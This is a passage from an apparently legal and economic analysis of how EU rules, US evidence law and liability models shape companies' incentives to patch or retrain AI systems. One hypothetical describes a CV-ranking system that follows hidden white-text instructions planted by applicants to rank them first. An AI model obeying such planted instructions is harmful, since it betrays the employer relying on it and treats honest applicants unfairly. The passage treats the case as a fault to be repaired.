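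The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts products on the market before 11 December 2027 from most of its requirements, unless their manufacturers substantially modify them after that date. Security fixes generally don't count as substantial modifications, so a manufacturer can repair an old product without losing the exemption, though the Act doesn't require it to. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, even for old products.

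The Act even encourages some manufacturers to move customers off old versions. A company that releases a substantially modified version of its software may stop patching earlier versions if users can switch to the new one without paying for it or for new equipment.

### Consumer contracts

Two EU directives from 2019 give consumers a contractual right to updates. Directive 2019/770 covers digital content and services, and Directive 2019/771 covers goods, including devices that contain software. The seller must notify consumers of the updates that keep the product in line with the contract and with what consumers can reasonably expect, and make sure they receive them. For a digital service subscription, this duty lasts until the subscription ends. A consumer who ignores an update after a proper warning can't hold the seller liable for the resulting fault.

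The directives cover more than security, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act. A subscriber could argue that people reasonably expect a chatbot not to encourage self-harm, and that the company therefore owes the subscriber a repair. The remedies are modest, though. The subscriber can demand the repair, pay less or end the contract, but compensation for an injury depends on other law.

Directive 2019/770 also restricts changes that go beyond what the contract requires. A consumer may cancel if such a change makes the service noticeably worse for them, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The rule gives companies a small reason to keep old versions available, but it shouldn't apply to repairs they already owe customers.

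### One retraining of a hiring system

Suppose a vendor sells the retailer's ranking system, which runs on the retailer's own computers and uses another company's language model. The vendor finds two faults. The system ranks people low if they took a career break for illness or childcare, and it follows instructions that applicants hide in their CVs, such as white text telling it to put them first. The vendor corrects both faults by retraining the system once, without changing its purpose.

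| Test | Does the retraining cross the threshold? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, system first sold in 2028, retraining planned | No | The vendor can release it once it passes the planned tests |
| AI Act, system first sold in 2028, retraining not planned | Probably, if rankings change appreciably between groups | The vendor must carry out a new assessment |
| AI Act, system first sold in 2026 | Uncertain, because there is no earlier assessment to compare | If it does, all the high-risk duties apply for the first time |
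| Commission's rule on general-purpose models | No, because it uses far too little computing power | The vendor does not become the language model's provider |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, if it adds no new security risk | If the system was first sold in 2028, the vendor must repair the hidden-text fault |
| Consumer directives | They have no such threshold | The vendor owes no update, because the retailer is a business and the applicants bought nothing |

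For the system first sold in 2028, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the vendor to repair the hidden-text fault quickly, since it is probably a security vulnerability, but the AI Act may require a new assessment before the vendor can release the retrained model. The vendor could remove hidden text from CVs straight away with a simple filter, which is unlikely to affect how the system ranks honest applicants, and correct the treatment of career breaks later.

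The system from 2026 is more troubling. Its vendor can make the security repair without losing the exemption under the Cyber Resilience Act, but correcting the bias might end the exemption under the AI Act, so the vendor could save money by leaving the bias in place. However, discrimination law still applies to the retailer, and the vendor's customers may insist on a repair if they risk discrimination claims.

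A substantial modification under the AI Act would also restart the time limit on product liability claims, since the Product Liability Directive uses the AI Act's test. This matters little here, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination.

### Choosing smaller changes to stay below the threshold

Companies might respond to these rules by choosing a different kind of update rather than not updating at all. Yew and colleagues suggest that a customer adapting a high-risk system could steer it with text prompts instead of training it further, even where the two methods have the same effect. The customer could then argue that it had not substantially modified the system and so did not have to take over the provider's duties.

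This is a prediction from the text of the law, and Yew and colleagues did not observe any company doing it. They looked for strategies that would obey the letter of the AI Act, defeat its purpose and save money, and they acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote. They support the plausibility of such behaviour with precedents from other fields, such as a Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. There can be hardly any evidence about the high-risk rules yet, because those duties do not begin until December 2027.

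Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification by its effect on a system's compliance or intended purpose, regardless of the technique used. A prompt instruction that alters how a system ranks older applicants could therefore be as substantial as retraining with the same result. But prompts are easy to change and leave few traces, so an authority may never learn that there was a change to assess.

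A smaller change can be at least as good for safety as a larger one. If a new instruction corrects the treatment of career breaks as effectively as retraining would, applicants benefit from getting the correction sooner. But they lose out if the vendor knows that the instruction works only some of the time and uses it anyway to avoid an assessment.

A company could also split a large change into many small updates, each below the threshold. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification. He acknowledges that these checks would add compliance work. They could also give companies a new reason to make fewer updates.

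## How American tort law treats later fixes

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment, so a developer can usually change a chatbot there without asking a regulator. The developer's lawyers worry more about how the change could be used in court. Juries usually decide injury cases that go to trial, and the plaintiff's lawyer would like to tell the jury that the company repaired the product soon after the accident. Whether the lawyer may do so depends on the court and the type of claim.

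### Rule 407

In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely, which would include a new filter, a retrained model or an added warning.

The drafting committee's main reason for the rule was to avoid discouraging safety. The committee also thought that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since a company may make one after a pure accident or after a customer's own carelessness. An English judge remarked in 1869 that the world gets wiser as it gets older, but that this does not show it was foolish before. This second reason would justify the rule even if no company had ever held back a repair for fear of a jury.

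A court may admit the repair for other purposes. Suppose the three families from the first section sue in federal court, and the company releases its update in March. If the company's expert testifies that nobody could have trained the model to break off such conversations, the feasibility of the change is in dispute, and the families may show that the company made it in March. The company can prevent this by conceding that the change was possible. The families can also use the update to prove control, for example if the company blames an app maker for the filters but later changed them itself. They can also use it for impeachment, which means challenging a witness's credibility. If an engineer swears that the old version was as safe as anyone could make it, the families can ask why the company then made it safer. Courts tend to read the impeachment exception narrowly, because otherwise almost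 any testimony defending a product would make the repair admissible.

Rule 407 limits what the jury hears, but it doesn't stop the families from demanding documents about the update before the trial. Many federal courts also admit the findings of the investigation that led to a repair, while excluding evidence of the repair itself. The jury may therefore hear about the company's tests of the old model even if it doesn't hear about the update. A company that wanted to keep a fault from a jury would gain more by not testing for it than by not repairing it.

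The rule also protects a company only in suits by people injured before the fix. A March update counts as a later fix if the victim was hurt in February, but not if she was hurt in April. The April victim might have used an app built on a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of the model that business customers can keep using until the developer retires it. Her lawyer could tell the jury that a safer version had been available for a month. A developer that has released a safer version therefore has a reason to move everyone to it quickly.

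Until 1997, Rule 407 mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct. Most federal appeals courts thought it also covered strict liability, but some disagreed. The 1997 amendment adopted the majority view by adding product defects and missing warnings to the list. It treats the maker of a mass-produced product like the owner of a broken staircase, who might not fix it if the repair could be used as evidence against them. California's supreme court had rejected that comparison in 1974.

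### Ault v. International Harvester

In November 1964, Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon near Mojave, California. It had been travelling at 10 to 15 miles an hour on a dry road, and neither Ault nor the driver could remember what happened. The gear box was broken. Ault's experts testified that its aluminium alloy had suffered metal fatigue and that the gear box had failed while the Scout was still on the road. The manufacturer, International Harvester, argued that the gear box had broken on impact, and blamed the accident on either the driver or the road collapsing. In 1967, the company started making the gear box from malleable iron, a stronger metal. A first jury could not agree on a verdict. A second jury heard about the change of metal and awarded Ault $700,000.

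Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of later fixes to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), Justice Mosk held for the majority that these words do not cover strict liability, where a plaintiff must prove a defect but not fault. He also thought the policy behind the exclusion, which is to avoid discouraging repairs, made no sense for mass producers. A landowner might leave a hole in the pavement for fear that a jury would hear about the repair. But a company that sells tens of thousands of vehicles would risk countless further lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it left them dangerous. Mosk found it "manifestly unrealistic" to expect a company to take that risk merely because one plaintiff could mention the improvement in court.

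Justice Clark dissented. He argued that selling a defective product is culpable conduct even if nobody was careless, because it breaches a legal duty. He also thought that design changes prove very little, because carmakers make hundreds of them every year, often to cut costs or increase sales. A jury that hears about only one of them may take it as an admission. He saw a real danger of that in this case, because the evidence on the gear box was closely balanced and Ault's lawyers had constantly emphasised the change. They also did not need evidence of the change to prove that iron was feasible, because International Harvester had fitted iron gear boxes to some vehicles before the accident.

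In a footnote, Clark doubted that section 1151 encourages repairs at all. He reasoned that a company can't rely on the exclusion when deciding whether to make a repair, because a court might later admit the repair as evidence for one of the permitted purposes. If he was right, admitting or excluding later fixes should make little difference to how many repairs companies make.

Neither judge had data on what manufacturers do. A hypothetical example shows when Mosk's prediction should hold. Suppose a company faces 30 claims of $10 million each over an old model, and evidence of a fix would raise each plaintiff's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. Releasing the fix then adds $30 million to the company's expected damages on those claims. If the fix also prevents 20 injuries a year, each of which would have led to a similar claim with a 40% chance of success, it saves $80 million a year, so the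 company should release it. But if the company plans to retire the model in three months, the fix saves only $20 million, and a company that considered only these figures would not release it. Mosk's reasoning is therefore weakest for a product that has already injured many people and will soon be retired. The figures leave out punitive damages, which a jury can award against a company that knowingly leaves people in danger.

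### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

*Ault* is likely to matter in the lawsuits over ChatGPT in California's state courts. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them, from four counties, under a single judge. The order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused the suits until that judge was in place. OpenAI supported coordination, but the plaintiffs in two of the suits opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

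The original twelve suits concern the GPT-4o model, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's safeguards. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, *Ault* lets the plaintiffs use such changes to support a strict liability claim. If it does not, they are left mainly with negligence, and section 1151 bars them from using the changes to prove it. A California court took this second approach with social media platforms, as the first section mentioned. Whether a chatbot is a product will therefore affect both what the plaintiffs have to prove and what the jury hears about OpenAI's changes.

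Plaintiffs can also claim both strict liability and negligence, as Ault did. The judge can then admit evidence of the change and tell the jurors to consider it only for the strict liability claim, though they may not keep the two claims separate.

California's test for a defective design makes a later fix especially useful to plaintiffs. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury considers, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. A fix that worked for millions of users at little cost supports the plaintiff's case on all of these points. Because many of the suits concern the same model, one fix could serve as evidence in many of them. A judge can still exclude that evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially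 outweighs its value.

| What the plaintiff wants to do with the update | Federal court | California court |
|---|---|---|
| Prove negligence | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Prove a design defect under strict liability | Not allowed | Allowed under *Ault* |
| Show that the change was feasible, after the company denies it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Show that a safer version existed before the plaintiff's injury | Rule 407 does not apply | Section 1151 does not apply |

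Other states are divided between the federal approach and California's. A developer that serves the whole country can't know which rule will apply in a future lawsuit, so it has to assume that a jury might hear about any update it makes.

### Warnings and recalls after the sale

These rules of evidence don't require a company to act on a dangerous product it has already sold. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* sets out the duties that do. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of American law in 1998. Courts often follow it but don't have to.

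Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. Four conditions must all hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

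A tractor maker may not know who owns its machines twenty years later, but a chatbot company has its users' email addresses and can show them a message on screen at almost no cost, so most of the conditions are easy to meet. The third, that people can act on the warning, is harder to meet for the chatbot that goes along with self-harm, because a user in despair may be unable to do so. A warning to parents might work better.

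Section 11 is more lenient about recalls. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government specifically ordered a recall or the seller began one voluntarily, and the seller then acted carelessly. The Institute feared that manufacturers would face enormous costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall the older versions.

Section 11's rule on voluntary recalls resembles the doctrine Gringras discusses, under which someone who starts to help can acquire a duty to do it properly. Suppose the chatbot company announces it has replaced the faulty model for all users, but a careless rollout leaves a tenth of them on the old version. If a court treated the replacement as a recall, section 11 could make the company liable to those users, even though it would have had no duty to recall the model if it had done nothing. This possible liability gives companies a reason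 to replace models carefully, but it may also slightly discourage them from starting a replacement.

For a company that hosts a chatbot, though, doing nothing is legally riskier than section 11 suggests. The section assumes that the seller has parted with the product, but a company that runs the model on its own computers supplies it again in every conversation. A plaintiff can attack that continuing supply as negligent without relying on any duty to recall. California law is also stricter than section 11 on products already sold. Its standard jury instructions allow jurors to find a manufacturer negligent if it learned of a danger after the sale and a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or retrofitted the product.

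### Gilead and the safer product that a company holds back

All of these duties concern dangerous or defective products. On 3 August 2026, the California Supreme Court considered a case about a company that sold an acceptable product and allegedly delayed a safer one.

Gilead Sciences sells two forms of the HIV drug tenofovir, known as TDF and TAF. The FDA approved TDF in October 2001. Soon afterwards, Gilead gave TAF to 20 patients for two weeks and compared them with 10 patients on TDF. Patients who later sued say the trial confirmed that TAF worked as well at a much lower dose, with less danger to kidneys, bones and teeth. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. The plaintiffs allege that it waited to profit from both drugs in turn. Gilead denies this and says the small trial did not show TAF to be better.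 The plaintiffs accepted that TDF was not defective, but argued that Gilead was negligent in delaying TAF.

In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), the court ruled for Gilead by six votes to one. Justice Groban wrote for the majority that a drug company owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to market a safer one. He had "substantial doubt" that a manufacturer can ever be negligent towards people hurt by a non-defective product, but assumed that it could and made an exception for these decisions.

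Most of his reasons concern how companies develop drugs. After an early trial, a company can't know that a new drug is safer, so it can't foresee that a delay will hurt anyone. Only about a third of drugs in phase 2 human trials advance to phase 3, and only 25 to 30% of those do well enough to go further. The link between the delay and an injury is also remote, because TAF had to pass larger trials, the regulator had to approve it, and each patient's doctor had to prefer it to TDF. Gilead estimated that completing the work would cost about $100 million, and the work took five years once the company resumed it.

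Groban also worried that if early signs of a safer alternative could create liability, companies might stop studying alternatives, or delay a good drug until they had tested every possible substitute. They might also make small improvements to existing drugs instead of looking for treatments for conditions that have none. In his view, companies already have good reasons to release safer products, including market share and reputation.

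That last point echoes *Ault*, but the worry about research is hard to reconcile with it. In 1974, the same court thought it unrealistic that a large manufacturer would give up improvements for fear of how a plaintiff might use them, yet in 2026 it thought manufacturers might plausibly avoid research for much the same reason. The two decisions are partly compatible, because the *Gilead* plaintiffs wanted a new and potentially very large source of liability, while *Ault* only allowed one more piece of evidence. But in both cases the court relied on its own prediction of what companies would do.

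Justice Evans, the sole dissenter, criticised the prediction in *Gilead*. She cited a 2013 study by the research organisation RAND, which found evidence of both large benefits and large costs from lawsuits over drugs but could not determine which were greater. The court had rejected a similar argument about innovation in an earlier case over warning labels because the drug company had no good evidence for it. Evans also thought patents weaken the usual incentives. Patients who needed tenofovir could buy it only from Gilead, which earned more than $100 billion from it between 2001 and 2021, so the company had little to fear from a competitor with a safer version. She would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew and whether it had good reasons for waiting.

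She also noticed that the majority's reasons support only part of its holding. The majority relied on the uncertainty of early trials, but its rule appears to protect a company that delays a safer drug even after the final trials have succeeded.

The decision doesn't protect a company whose existing product is defective. Groban left in place the ordinary claims over defective design, missing warnings and fraud, and noted that a plaintiff may still use a better alternative design to show that a drug was negligently designed. The families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT itself was defective, so *Gilead* does not defeat their claims. If they fail to prove that defect, they are unlikely to win by arguing that OpenAI should have released something safer sooner.

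The *Gilead* majority expressly left other industries undecided, so whether the ruling applies to software is open, though the majority warned that the plaintiffs' theory could make carmakers liable for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner. Several of its reasons don't fit chatbots well. A developer can test an update in days or weeks and release it without a regulator's approval or a doctor's involvement. Groban stressed that the plaintiffs wanted more than a duty to sell a safer drug that was already developed and approved. A duty to release an update that a company has finished and tested but decided to withhold would be much closer to that narrower duty. His concern about juries second-guessing how a company spends its research budget also applies here, but mainly to updates that still need a lot of work. Medical AI that needs the regulator's clearance for each major change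 is more like TAF.

The court may still reject such a claim. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have held that no manufacturer in any industry is liable without a defect, and she criticised the majority for creating uncertainty. Three of the judges in the majority wrote separately to stress that they had assumed a wider duty only for the sake of argument.

If the court did extend *Gilead* to software, the effect on updates would depend on whether the old version was defective. A company with a defective chatbot would still pay for the injuries it caused, so fixing it would save the company money. A company whose chatbot was imperfect but not defective would face the imbalance described in the first section, because it would pay nothing for leaving the chatbot unchanged but could be liable if an update introduced a defect.

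### Two proposals to make AI models products by statute

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Under the bill, a business that deploys someone else's system can become liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system in a way the developer neither authorised nor anticipated. The EU uses the concept of substantial modification for a different purpose. Under the bill, a developer's own update does not move responsibility to anyone else.

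The AI LEAD Act otherwise largely applies familiar ideas about reasonable care and alternative designs to updates, so the same update could help both sides. The developer could cite it as evidence of care towards everyone who used the system afterwards, while a plaintiff hurt earlier could cite it as the design the developer should have chosen from the start. Because the claim would be federal, the plaintiff could bring it in federal court, where Rule 407 would normally exclude evidence of the update for that purpose.

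In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Like the AI LEAD Act, it shifts responsibility only when somebody other than the developer alters the model. Even then, the developer remains the manufacturer if it could reasonably have foreseen the alteration when it released the model or last updated it. An update can thus widen the developer's responsibility a little. If a developer learns after release that customers strip out a safeguard, and then issues an update, it can no longer claim that the alteration was unforeseeable.

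The model bill is much more specific about what a developer should do after release. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would have to consider:

- whether people could understand, direct and stop the model as the developer designed, released and maintained it
- whether the developer monitored the model, accepted reports of harm, and investigated, updated or withdrew the model in good time
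- whether it tested the model again after fine-tuning it, materially increasing its capabilities or changing how it was deployed

In the chatbot example, leaving complaints unread for a year would count against the company on the second point, and so would withholding a finished update. The third point makes updates more expensive, because a company that retrains the model to respond better to despair would be expected to test it again. But a careful company would retest anyway, and the bill requires only testing that is reasonable in scope.

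The bill also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for faults. They would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If the records for the relevant period were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case.

Unlike the EU's rules, the model bill has no grandfather clause. It would apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the AI model. A developer could not stay under the old law by leaving a 2025 model unchanged, and its risk of liability would grow each year as the model's safeguards fell further behind.

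The bill contains no rule on whether later fixes can be used as evidence, so each state that adopted it would continue to apply its own. In California, plaintiffs could use the same update twice, once under *Ault* to show that the old version was defective and once under the bill to show that the developer had been slow to respond. A legislature that wanted to encourage updates could add a clause excluding later fixes as proof of an earlier defect, as Rule 407 does. But this would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence, and the case for it depends on whether companies hold back fixes because they fear plaintiffs will use them as evidence.

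## What economic models predict

Economic models can show when holding back fixes would be profitable for companies, but not how often companies do it. The simplest model uses the inequality from the first section but leaves out goodwill, re-approval and the cost of counting as a new product. A developer then releases an update if S > C + N + E, where S is the future damages the update avoids, and C, N and E are the costs of testing, new faults and pending cases.

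### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, an update would prevent 100 injuries of $1 million each over the rest of a model's life. If the developer has a 30% chance of having to pay for each injury, the update saves it an expected $30 million. To update, the developer spends $1 million on testing, and it expects to pay $1 million for new faults and lose an extra $4 million in pending cases over the old version. It therefore expects to gain $24 million by updating.

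If the chance of paying for an old injury falls to 1%, the saving falls to $1 million while the costs stay at $6 million, so the developer freezes the model. If injuries from new faults still carry a 30% chance of liability, $1 million in expected damages corresponds to about three injuries. The public would still want the update, because it prevents 100 injuries and causes about three. The developer breaks even when its chance of paying for an old injury is 6%.

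At 1%, an update would cost the developer $2 million and save it $1 million, even without the pending cases. At 30%, the developer would freeze the model only if the pending cases cost more than $28 million. The decision depends much more on what the developer pays for leaving the old version in use than on the pending cases.

Strict liability for continuing harm therefore favours updating. Liability rules risk discouraging updates when they create the imbalance described in the first section, where a company is liable for changing a product but not for leaving it alone.

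Strict liability may not be enough, though, if few victims sue. The 30% could mean that 60% of injured users sue and half of them win. If 2% connect their injury to the chatbot and sue, and half of those win, the developer's chance of paying for an injury is 1%, even under strict liability.

### Pending cases and the model's remaining life

The $4 million could come from 40 pending claims of $1 million each, if the update raised each plaintiff's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Suppose the developer plans to retire the old version in 20 months, and the 100 injuries would occur at a steady rate of five a month. Each month after the update then saves $1.45 million ($1.5 million for old injuries minus $50,000 for new ones).

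| Pending claims | Extra damages if the developer updates | Remaining life needed for the update to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.7 months |
| 40 | $4 million | 3.4 months |
| 100 | $10 million | 7.6 months |
| 200 | $20 million | 14.5 months |
| 300 | $30 million | 21.4 months |

With 300 claims, the developer freezes the model because 20 months is too short. With 40 claims, it would freeze the model only if it planned to retire it within about three months.

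Retiring the model may not help the developer, because plaintiffs can also point to a successor that lacks the fault. Freezing the model then only postpones the evidence, which helps the developer if the cases end first. If all 40 cases will finish within a month, holding the update back for that month saves the developer $4 million. It costs about $1.5 million in damages for new injuries, or nearly $2 million if the update later strengthens those claims too. The developer therefore waits, and about five people are hurt whom the update would have protected. An outsider could easily mistake the delay for ordinary testing.

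### Fixes that invite lawsuits

The example takes the number of claims as given, but a fix can also alert people who hadn't thought of suing. Ben-Shahar (2005) based a model on this possibility in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, a draft written soon after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx.

In the model, a company sells a product that everyone believes is safe. It then privately learns that the product is harmful with probability q. It can recall the product, keep selling it, or first pay for a study that shows whether it is harmful. Continued sales are worth V. If the product is harmful, its future users will suffer injuries costing H, but the product causes only a share π of them. The rest would have happened anyway, as many heart attacks would have happened without Vioxx. There are α past users for every future user. Courts can't find out what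 the company knew.

Strict liability works well in this model as long as victims and courts can tell which injuries the product caused. The company pays for past injuries whether or not it recalls the product, so they don't affect its choice. It recalls the product when V is less than the expected future harm, qπH, which is also when a recall is best for society.

Ben-Shahar then assumes that people treat a recall as a confession. Without a recall, only the share π of injured users win compensation. After a recall, all the injured past users sue and win, including those whose injuries had another cause. The company now recalls the product only if

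V < qH[π − α(1 − π)]

The term α(1 − π) measures how much the fear of lawsuits reduces the company's willingness to recall the product. As a hypothetical example, let V, the value of continued sales, be $15 million, H be $100 million, q be 50% and π be 80%. The expected future harm is $40 million, which exceeds V, so a recall would benefit society. With two past users for every future user, the company recalls the product if continued sales are worth less than $20 million, so it issues the recall. With three, the threshold falls to $10 million, and the company keeps selling. With four, the threshold is zero, and a recall is unprofitable however little the product earns.

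In Ben-Shahar's model, a company with a long sales history has more to lose by drawing attention to the old product. This contradicts the *Ault* court's prediction that mass producers would make improvements anyway. The court would be right if a recall had no effect on claims over past injuries.

Unlike a recall, a software update lets the company keep selling the product. If an update removes the danger completely, its cost replaces V in the formula. With three past users for every future user, the company would still release any update that cost less than $10 million. Since many updates cost far less than withdrawing a product, fear of lawsuits should block fewer updates than recalls. But with four past users for every future user, the company would refuse even a free update. A popular chatbot near the end of its life could easily reach that ratio.

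The result depends heavily on the assumption that everybody sues and wins. Ben-Shahar also gives a formula for smaller increases in successful claims. If a fix raised the share of injured users who win from 80% to only 85%, the company would refuse a free update only if it had at least 16 past users for every future one. Drug recalls can increase claims much more. Ben-Shahar reports that nobody had sued over the cholesterol drug Baycol before its recall in 2001, and that people filed nearly 15,000 suits within a year. A recall like that makes the news, whereas few users may notice a new chatbot filter.

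The same fear reduces research into risks. If a product has three past users for every future one, a study that settled whether it was harmful would be worth $7.5 million to society, because the study could prevent an unnecessary recall of a safe product. The company would pay at most $2.5 million for the study, because it expects to keep selling without it, and evidence of harm would lead to a recall, which would prompt lawsuits.

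The assumption that courts can't discover what the company knew also matters here. If they could, they might award punitive damages for a deliberate delay. Ben-Shahar doubts that courts could reliably establish when a company learned of a risk and how serious it looked at the time. AI developers often have dated test results and conversation logs, so these facts may be easier to establish for a chatbot than they were for a drug in 2004.

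### The economic case for excluding later fixes

Ben-Shahar concludes that Rule 407 restores the right incentive to recall products. This follows almost directly from the assumption that excluding the recall from evidence keeps the share of successful claims at π. Ben-Shahar acknowledges that a recall can still alert victims and their lawyers, who may then find other evidence. In that case, the rule only reduces the problem.

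In *Subsequent Remedial Measures 2000 and Beyond* (2000), Carver, a trial lawyer who represents manufacturers, reaches a similar conclusion using tables of invented numbers. Each unit has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 accident, and the victim has a 50% chance of winning, so the manufacturer expects to pay $50 per unit. A design change costing $10 per new unit lowers the manufacturer's expected cost for that unit, including the change, to $38. But if juries hear about the change, victims of the old design win 75% of the time, and the expected cost of each old unit rises to $75.

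The manufacturer therefore loses $25 on every old unit and saves $12 on every new one. It makes the change only if it expects to sell slightly more than two new units for each old one. If courts always exclude evidence of the change, making it is profitable even for a single new unit. Uncertainty about the law can also prevent the change. If half the courts admit the evidence, the expected loss on each old unit is $12.50, which is more than the $12 saved on each new one, so a manufacturer with equal numbers of old and new units still doesn't make the change.

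In Carver's second example, a manufacturer is deciding whether to recall 5,000 units, 400 of which have already had accidents. Doing nothing costs the manufacturer $430,000. A recall costs $374,800 if courts exclude it from evidence and $474,800 if they admit it, so the manufacturer leaves the units in use if courts admit it. Carver puts the break-even point at 337 accidents, but this compares the cost of a recall after 337 accidents with the cost of no recall after 400. If both costs are calculated for the same number of accidents, a recall stops saving money at 230.

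An update to a hosted chatbot is more like the recall, because it replaces the old version for everyone. Snapshots and downloaded models are more like the old units, which stay in use after the design changes. For these models, Rule 407 is narrower than the rule Carver has in mind, which would exclude evidence of any improvement, no matter when the company made it.

In the worked example at the start, excluding the update from evidence changes the developer's decision only if its chance of paying for an old injury is between 2% and 6%. Below 2%, the update isn't financially worthwhile even without the pending cases, and above 6% it is worthwhile despite them. With 200 pending claims instead of 40, the range widens to 2–22%. Exclusion is therefore most useful for products with many open claims and a moderate risk of liability for future injuries. It does little where companies pay almost nothing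 for old faults.

Exclusion also reduces victims' compensation. Ben-Shahar accepts that in the model, better recall incentives lead to fewer injuries, but that compensation falls by more than the harm does. He argues that consumers would still gain overall, because needless injuries raise prices and keep useful products off the market. But that gain is spread over all consumers and does little for an injured person who loses a case for lack of evidence.

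### Hindsight and duties after the sale

Some courts judge a design by what people know at the time of the trial, even if nobody knew it when the company sold the product. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a working paper published in a journal the following year, examines this practice and gives asbestos litigation as a prominent example. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010), a survey of formal models, cites the published version as showing that hindsight rules improve companies' incentives to correct safety problems after a product reaches the market. But such rules also distort decisions about launching the product, according to Ben-Shahar's recall paper.

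The worked example suggests why judging liability in hindsight could favour updates. If a fault was undiscoverable when the model was released, a rule based on knowledge at that time might leave the developer with a 1% chance of paying for each injury. A hindsight rule might raise that chance to 30%, and the developer would then release the update. The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects has a similar but milder effect.

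Daughety and Reinganum also model a company that learns, after the sale but before anyone is hurt, how much harm its product will do. If the company faces no liability, it does nothing, even if a cheap warning would prevent the harm. Either strict liability or a duty to warn after the sale can make it act.

A duty to warn and strict liability lead to different outcomes because lawsuits are expensive. Suppose a product is worth $100 to its user, contacting the user costs $1, and each side would spend $30 on a lawsuit. If the company learns that the product will do $150 of harm, under a duty to warn it warns the user, who throws the product away. Under strict liability, the company buys the product back for $100, because it would otherwise pay $150 in damages and $60 in legal costs. If the harm is only $60, the user is better off keeping the product, and the duty to warn doesn't apply. Under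 strict liability, however, the company still buys the product back, because it would otherwise pay $120 in damages and legal costs.

Daughety and Reinganum rank the duty to warn first and strict liability second, as long as legal costs are moderate. Very high legal costs can make strict liability worse than no liability. Their calculations draw on a model by Spier, a Harvard law professor, in which some users value the product more than others. Under strict liability, the company offers too little to buy the product back, and too many people keep using it. The duty to warn again works best. Spier also finds that a company that can buy back its products later has less reason to design them safely initially.

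These rankings assume that users respond sensibly to a warning, which is doubtful when a chatbot goes along with a user's self-harm. A closer equivalent for such a chatbot would be a duty to repair a known fault when the repair costs less than the harm it prevents. To enforce that duty, courts would have to find out what the developer knew and what the repair would have cost, neither of which they need to know under strict liability.

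### Models of software patches

Patching software differs from repairing cars because one patch can serve every customer. A patch that costs $1 million to develop costs $1,000 per customer if there are 1,000 customers, and 10 cents if there are 10 million. *Sell first, fix later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) shows that this gives a software company a reason to release a product early with more bugs and patch it later, when it has more customers. A company without competitors still releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. An earlier version of the paper (Arora and colleagues, 2003) adds a competitor. The company whose product offers customers more value then releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but invests more in patching.

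These incentives come from costs and sales, so companies would have reasons to patch even without lawsuits. But a company that can repair its product cheaply later may be more willing to release it with faults that early users will encounter. Liability for injuries to those users would reduce that willingness, provided that the company didn't then face greater liability for the repair itself.

*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay, 2011) compares how liability and patching affect a monopolist's decision about security. Whether liability helps depends mainly on how losses differ between customers. Patching can improve security and benefit society however those losses vary, as long as patches are cheap for customers to install or for the company to develop. *Essays on Software Market*, a 2007 dissertation by Kim, had already found that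 liability guarantees neither better security nor a gain for society. The outcome depends partly on how much customers will pay for quality, how aware they are of security, and how cheaply the company can improve it.

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) adds the risk that users pose to one another. Installing a patch takes time and money, so many users don't do it, and attackers can use the unpatched computers to reach others. Attackers may also exploit a fault before a patch exists (a zero-day attack). The paper compares making the vendor pay for users' losses, making it pay users' patching costs, and setting a minimum security standard.

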